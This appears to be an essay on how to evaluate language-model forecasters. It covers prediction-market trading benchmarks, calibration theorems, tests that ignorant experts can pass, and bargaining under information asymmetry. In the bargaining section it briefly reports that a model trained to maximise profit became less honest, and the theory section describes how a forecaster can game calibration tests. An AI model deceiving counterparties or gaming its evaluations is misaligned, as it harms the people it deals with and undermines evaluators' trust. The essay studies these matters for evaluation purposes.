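Researchers have also tested language models as traders on prediction markets, where other people's orders set the prices and the model can pick a side or decline. For *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) recorded news and outstanding orders from Polymarket between February 6 and 12, 2026. They asked seven models what to buy in 5,097 markets that later resolved, and simulated the purchases against the recorded orders, staking more when the model was more confident.

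| Model | Bets it got right | Average confidence | Return on money invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 0.859 | +17.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 0.855 | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | 0.871 | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 0.838 | −11.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.1% | 0.862 | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 0.836 | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 0.808 | −25.2% |

Cheng and colleagues take the results as evidence of a gap between fluent language and "genuine probabilistic reasoning". But a model could also lose because the traders behind the prices had more information. Unlike the tester with the coin, nobody in the simulation chose to bet against the models after seeing their answers, but the prices already reflected what informed traders had learned.

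But the models had more protection than the victim of the coin bets. They saw the market's prices, were instructed to treat lopsided orders as a sign of informed trading, and could skip any market without a penalty. A model that knew less than the market could have deferred to the price and lost nothing. Its losses suggest that it gave its own information too much weight, even if its forecast was a reasonable reading of the news. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it also instructed the models to look for bets where their view differed significantly from the market's.

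The two profitable models may have been lucky. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which was 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even with 5,100 independent bets, those average returns would be only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. The ratios for Grok, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax were between −0.17 and −0.22, far too low to be bad luck if the bets were even roughly independent.

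In a comparison of three of the models by subject, their stated confidence stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 in every subject, although they did well on politics and lost heavily on cryptocurrencies. To score these forecasts, the Brier score needs only the results, which Cheng and colleagues had, but they didn't use it because, they said, these markets offer no reliable reference probabilities. If they had asked for a probability in every market, including the ones a model skipped, they could have measured the forecasts separately from the choice of bets.

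In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi between January 12 and March 9, 2026. All six lost money, by 16.0% to 30.8%. From February 9, the same models traded on Polymarket too, where they lost 1.1% on average. On Kalshi they had to use a fixed list of 29 market series, but on Polymarket they could search for markets themselves. The periods also differed in length, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the choice of markets. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no trades on Kalshi in a three-day trial with simulated money.

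Zhang and colleagues describe profit as "calibration against the crowd", but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can lose to a better-informed one, as the forecaster without a barometer did. They also treat a winning ticket bought at $0.20 as a sign of real predictive skill. A single win is weak evidence of skill, because one in five such tickets wins even if the market's price is right.

Trading results also depend on decisions other than the forecast. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed market data with the same forecaster and found that rules for choosing bets, setting their size and limiting risk materially improved the results, though the sample was modest. In PolyBench, the two profitable models' returns shrank as the base stake rose from $10 to $1,000, because larger orders used up the cheapest tickets.

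*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduces a forecasting test called Prophet Arena, reports calibration errors and market returns separately. To interpret the returns, an evaluator should also compare them with those of a program that picks sides at random in the same markets, with the same stakes. Suppose a model buys 100 tickets at 0.52 each when the midpoint between the buying and selling prices is 0.50, and 45 of them pay out 1 each. The model loses 7. If the midpoints were right, the random program's expected loss would be 2, which is the cost of the spread. The other 5 come from the model's choice of sides and could reflect chance, poor reasoning or news that traders had and the model didn't.

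## What an equally informed evaluator misses, and the case for a better-informed one

An evaluator who follows the equal-information condition won't mistake a model's ignorance for bad reasoning, but will also pass some useless forecasters. The forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A model that gives 0.5 to every claim and to its negation can be coherent too, as long as no three of the claims exclude one another. Dragonevskiy adds a "coherent flat-earther", whose false beliefs are all consistent with one another. A tester who uses only prices and logic can't guarantee a profit from any of these forecasters.

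### Coherent dogmatism

Dragonevskiy found signs of this in an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, before training it against any bettor. Within a single question format, the median arbitrage profit from its answers was only 0.0001. He then scored each answer's confidence from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). For every kind of claim, about nine in ten answers scored at least 0.7, which corresponds to a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05.

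Some of the claims were about invented things, for which the model should answer 0.5. SmolLM3, a small model from another family, was much less confident about invented subjects than about real ones. An evaluator can therefore catch some dogmatism without knowing more than the model, by asking about things nobody could know. But to catch a confident false belief about something real, such as the height of a mountain, the evaluator has to know the correct answer.

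Training a model to be coherent can make this problem worse. Dragonevskiy first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on factual questions while penalising it for exploitable prices. In two of the four runs, the model ended up doing no better than chance on questions that chain several comparisons together. He found that training could fail by moving every probability to 0.5, or by making the probabilities extreme and consistent but no longer tied to the truth.

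He then added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on statements whose truth he knew. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for stability, and a ninth narrowly missed it. The model no longer lost factual accuracy, and its incoherence on negations almost disappeared. The calibration term may not explain all of the improvement, because he also began saving the best version from each run and, in these ten runs, gave the bettor's profit less weight. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts.

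The calibration term requires the trainer to know which statements are true. Using this knowledge is fair because the trainer applies the same penalty rule whatever the model answers. Using it also gives the model an incentive to be right as well as consistent.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Calibration tests do use results, but the forecaster who always says 30% still passes them. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a language model that gets 30% of its answers right and reports 30% confidence in every one. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) also points out that a model needs only its average accuracy to look calibrated in this way.

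Real confidence measures show a milder version of the problem. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the agreement between its repeated answers, and a signal taken from inside the model. All three had statistically indistinguishable calibration errors of about 4 percentage points. Yet agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, so it was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of this difference could be because the measures were not all tested on the same questions.

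Low resolution makes even a well-calibrated model less useful to users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as is typical. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

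In an example from Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score.

### How to be calibrated on any sequence

The forecaster who always says 30% has to know the long-run frequency of rain to be calibrated. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that.

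A weaker test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of wet days, shows how this is possible. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0 on the first day, and from then on a probability of 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry one. The sum of the forecasts can differ from the number of wet days by at most 1. After 100 days, the average forecast is therefore within 0.01 of the share of wet days, regardless of the weather.

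This trick fails a proper calibration test, which checks the days with each forecast separately. If it rains at random on 30% of days, it will rain on only about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 100%. To pass the proper test on every possible sequence, a forecaster must randomize. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who controls the weather can cause a failure by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

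Foster and Vohra imagine a game against such an opponent, whom they call Nature. Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof:

1. Limit the forecasts to multiples of 1/*k*, such as tenths, and fix a large number of days.
2. Suppose Nature reveals its rule for choosing the weather, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then calculate each day's probability of rain and state the nearest allowed value. The calibration error will be small.
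3. The forecaster can therefore do well against any rule it has been told. By the minimax theorem, some randomised way of forecasting does equally well against every rule without being told.

Nature can know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts. The only thing hidden from it is the outcome of the forecaster's random draw (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). The forecaster needs to know past results but nothing about how the weather works.

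### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result to stricter tests. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and rarely rejects a forecaster who states the true probabilities. If the test passes such a forecaster at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on every sequence of results. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. A random choice between several rules for the weather is itself a rule for the weather, so the test has to pass a forecaster who states the probabilities that this combined rule implies.

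*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) removed the fixed end date. Its result covers every test that rejects a forecaster using only the outcomes and forecasts so far. The forecaster knows which test the tester will use, and the tester knows nothing about the process that produces the outcomes.

Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 for his forecasts but fines him 10 if her test rejects them. The test rejects true probabilities 5% of the time, so an informed Bob expects to gain 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and accepts the contract. An ignorant Bob who can pass 95% of the time expects the same gain and also accepts, so Alice cannot tell from his acceptance whether he is informed.

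Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help Alice. If Bob knows how she will choose between tests, he can treat her choice as one randomised test and prepare for that, though he can't prepare for every possible test at once.

Alice can do better if Bob has to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every day after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that rejects the true theory with probability zero. However an ignorant expert randomizes his choice of theory, there are sequences on which he would fail the test, though they don't claim that he is likely to fail. This approach is more practical with language models than with people, because an evaluator can give copies of the model different invented histories and record what each one forecasts.

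The other solutions mostly give the tester some advantage. In their survey, Foster and Vohra describe a test based on factoring, in which the results spell out a large number followed by its factors. The test fails anyone who gave the correct factors a low probability, so an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only by factoring large numbers. A tester can also sometimes catch an ignorant forecaster by knowing what kind of process produces the results, or by having an informed forecaster for comparison.

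Bob's strategies require a record of earlier forecasts and results. A model answering in a fresh session doesn't have that record, so these theorems don't mean that language models are already cheating in this way. The theorems matter more for a system that forecasts the same kind of event every day and sees its own score.

### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can even protect itself against bets. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) change the order of moves in the betting game. Each day, the tester first announces how many tickets it would buy at every possible price, using negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then names the price, before either knows the result. If *S*(*p*) is the number of tickets the tester buys at price *p*, and *y* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, the tester gains *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*).

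The forecaster can always stop the tester from gaining if *S* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps:

- If the tester would buy nothing at some price, the forecaster names that price and no trade happens.
- If the tester would buy at every price, the forecaster names 1, so the tester can't gain whether or not it rains.
- If the tester would sell at every price, the forecaster names 0, and again the tester can't gain.

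A continuous rule can't change from buying to selling without passing through zero, so these are the only possibilities. But a rule that jumps can avoid zero. For example, a tester might buy one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. If Nature makes it rain exactly when the price is below 0.5, this tester gains at least 0.5 every day.

The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the weather, but a better-informed tester that has to announce its betting rule first may give its information away. Suppose the tester has a barometer and knows that today's chance of rain is 0.6. It announces that it will buy 10 × (0.6 − *p*) tickets at price *p*. The forecaster names 0.6, which is the best forecast anyone with a barometer could make. Likewise, a tester that has seen the covered coin land heads will buy at every price below 1, so the forecaster correctly names 1.

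In an ordinary betting test, the model names its price before the tester chooses a side, so it has no such protection. The results make different assumptions about who knows what:

| Result | What the forecaster knows | What the other side knows | What the forecaster can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on any sequence | Past results | Nature knows the method and past forecasts, but not the random draw | Calibration in the long run |
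| Passing a test that rarely rejects the truth | Which test the tester will use | The tester sees only forecasts and results | A pass rate about as high as an informed expert's |
| Handing over a complete theory | Which test the tester will use | The tester also sees forecasts for histories that never happen | No high pass rate on every sequence |
| Defensive forecasting | The tester's bets at every price | The tester may know anything, but commits first to a continuous rule | The tester never gains |

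Defensive forecasting is also useful for making forecasts. According to *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026), many current algorithms for staying calibrated over time fit this framework. The forecasts can adapt quickly. When Vovk and his coauthors switched a random series of ones and zeros to all zeros, their forecasts soon fell. But the method corrects only errors that the tester's bets would reveal, so its value depends on what the tester takes into account when betting.

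### The case for a tester who knows more

These results support a strong argument against equal information. A tester who knows nothing about the process can't reliably tell an expert from someone who has learned how to pass the test. A proper scoring rule only partly solves this problem. The forecaster who always says 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21, which is the best possible score if nothing predicts rain, but a poor one if a barometer does. To judge whether 0.21 is good, the tester needs to know how predictable rain is or have a better forecaster for comparison.

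An equally informed tester also lacks whatever knowledge the model lacks. If a model's training data repeats a false claim about a medicine, a tester limited to the same data will find the model's confidence reasonable. A patient who takes the medicine needs someone to notice that the claim is false. Most users want to know whether they can rely on an answer, and missing knowledge can hurt them as much as faulty reasoning.

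Models will also deal with people and programs that know more than they do. Companies are starting to let language models negotiate purchases, and Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that firms need to know whether these agents will sign contracts that lose money. A supplier knows its own costs and a repair shop knows what is wrong with the car, and both will use that information even if it makes the deal unfair.

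Some mistakes appear only when the other side knows more. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play customers and sellers. Each customer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer whose problem is solved receives 10. In one version, sellers have to charge for the treatment they actually provide. Two sets of prices show what the customer has to work out:

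| Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Seller's profit on each | What the seller will do | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 and −1 | Always provides the cheap treatment | 2 |

The lower prices are the worse offer, and a customer can work this out without knowing which problem it has. Erlei and Meub found that the GPT-5.1 customers focused on how low the prices were rather than on the incentives they gave the seller. A test in which nobody had private information would not have revealed this weakness.

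### Measuring exposure under its own name

The best reply to this argument is that these tests are worth running, but they measure exposure rather than miscalibration. Exposure is a model's average loss to a party with specified extra information on specified terms. For example, a model that prices the covered coin at 0.5 loses 0.5 per flip to a tester who has looked. If an evaluator reported that loss as miscalibration, a developer might try to fix reasoning that is already sound.

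The evaluator should therefore report separate measures of exposure, coherence, calibration and what the model knows. Models can rank differently on these measures. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score for its stated confidence.

The model's exposure also depends on the betting terms, such as whether it may decline bets or quote separate prices for buying and selling. The evaluator should report these terms, what the other side knew, and how capable it was.

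The last point matters because extra information doesn't guarantee a better deal. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over goods such as rice. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller had a lower minimum, so a deal could benefit both. Game theory predicts that a side that knows both limits will capture most of the gain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the less informed side got most of it instead, taking 70% as the buyer and 68% as the seller. The other four models also did better when they knew less than the other side.

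Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed models often opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit, while the informed ones made softer opening offers and conceded more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly reports that giving the seller extra information helped the buyer more than the seller. An evaluator who used such a weak opponent would find little exposure, but a skilled human negotiator with the same information might find much more. Model opponents may also improve. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model to maximise profits, it got better deals and became less honest.

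An evaluator can vary the information advantage in steps. In a bargaining test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier received one of three levels of information: a vague hint that the buyer was in a hurry; confirmation that the buyer was in a hurry and had no other supplier; or that confirmation plus the buyer's maximum budget. The supplier exploited the buyer at the highest level, while moderate levels could cause the market to fail. Repeating a test at several levels shows how much the other side has to know before the model starts to lose.

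Part of a model's exposure can still come from faulty reasoning, as it did with the GPT-5.1 customers. To separate faulty reasoning from missing information, the evaluator can calculate what an ideal reasoner with only the model's information would gain or lose on the same terms. That reasoner would gain 5 on average by choosing the seller who charges 3 and 7. A model that chose the other seller would gain 2, and the difference of 3 would come from its own mistake. With the covered coin, the ideal reasoner would lose as much as the model, so none of the loss comes from faulty reasoning.

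Exposure matters just as much under a separate name, and a company choosing a purchasing agent may reasonably care more about it than about coherence.

### A fact the model could have looked up

Ignorance is harder to separate from bad reasoning when the model could easily have found the missing fact. Suppose a delivery company asks a model with web search for the probability that a bridge will be open at noon. The model answers 0.6 without searching. The night before, the highway agency had posted a notice that the bridge would be closed all day. An evaluator who has read the notice sells the model a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the bridge is open, and keeps the money.

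It is reasonable to count the notice as part of the model's information, because the model had permission to search and would have needed only a few seconds. If unread pages never counted, a model could avoid blame for any mistake by not looking anything up. Vovk and colleagues let the tester's bets depend on useful information to catch a forecaster who ignores it, which is fair because the forecaster has it too. Expertise also includes the ability to find things out. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that letting experts gather information before reporting makes it easier to write a contract that they will accept and impostors will refuse.

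However, a model can't use the contents of a page it hasn't read. For someone who knows only that the bridge is old and often under repair, 0.6 may be the right probability. The web answers so many questions that if every page counted as available evidence, almost any wrong answer would look careless. An evaluator who already knows about the notice can easily overestimate how obvious it was to search for it.

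Models may also be bad at judging when they need help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they answered. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before solving maths problems predicted which ones it would get right no better than chance, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its confidence afterwards scored 0.79. The improvement was smaller for factual recall, but confidence before answering still looks like an unreliable guide to when a model should search.

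It is most reasonable to count available information if the model had the tools to find it and good reason to expect, before searching, that a search would be worthwhile. A model that gives the bridge a 0.6 chance of being open expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A search with a 50% chance of settling the question reduces the expected penalty by 0.12, so the model should search if the test adds a penalty of 0.01 per search. If the only evidence were a comment on an obscure forum that a search had a 2% chance of finding, the expected reduction would be about 0.005, and the model would be right not to search.

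By this standard, the highway agency's notice belongs to the model's information set, because agencies routinely post closures online. The evaluator should report this mistake, a failure to search, separately from the quality of the probability, because a model that searched and still answered 0.6 would have a different problem.

An evaluator can distinguish these problems by asking a large set of similar questions under three conditions: letting the model decide whether to search, telling it to search before answering, and putting the relevant page in the prompt. If telling the model to search greatly improves its forecasts, it probably wasn't searching when it should have. If the forecasts improve only when the page is in the prompt, the model probably couldn't find the page. If they remain poor even then, the model isn't using the information well.
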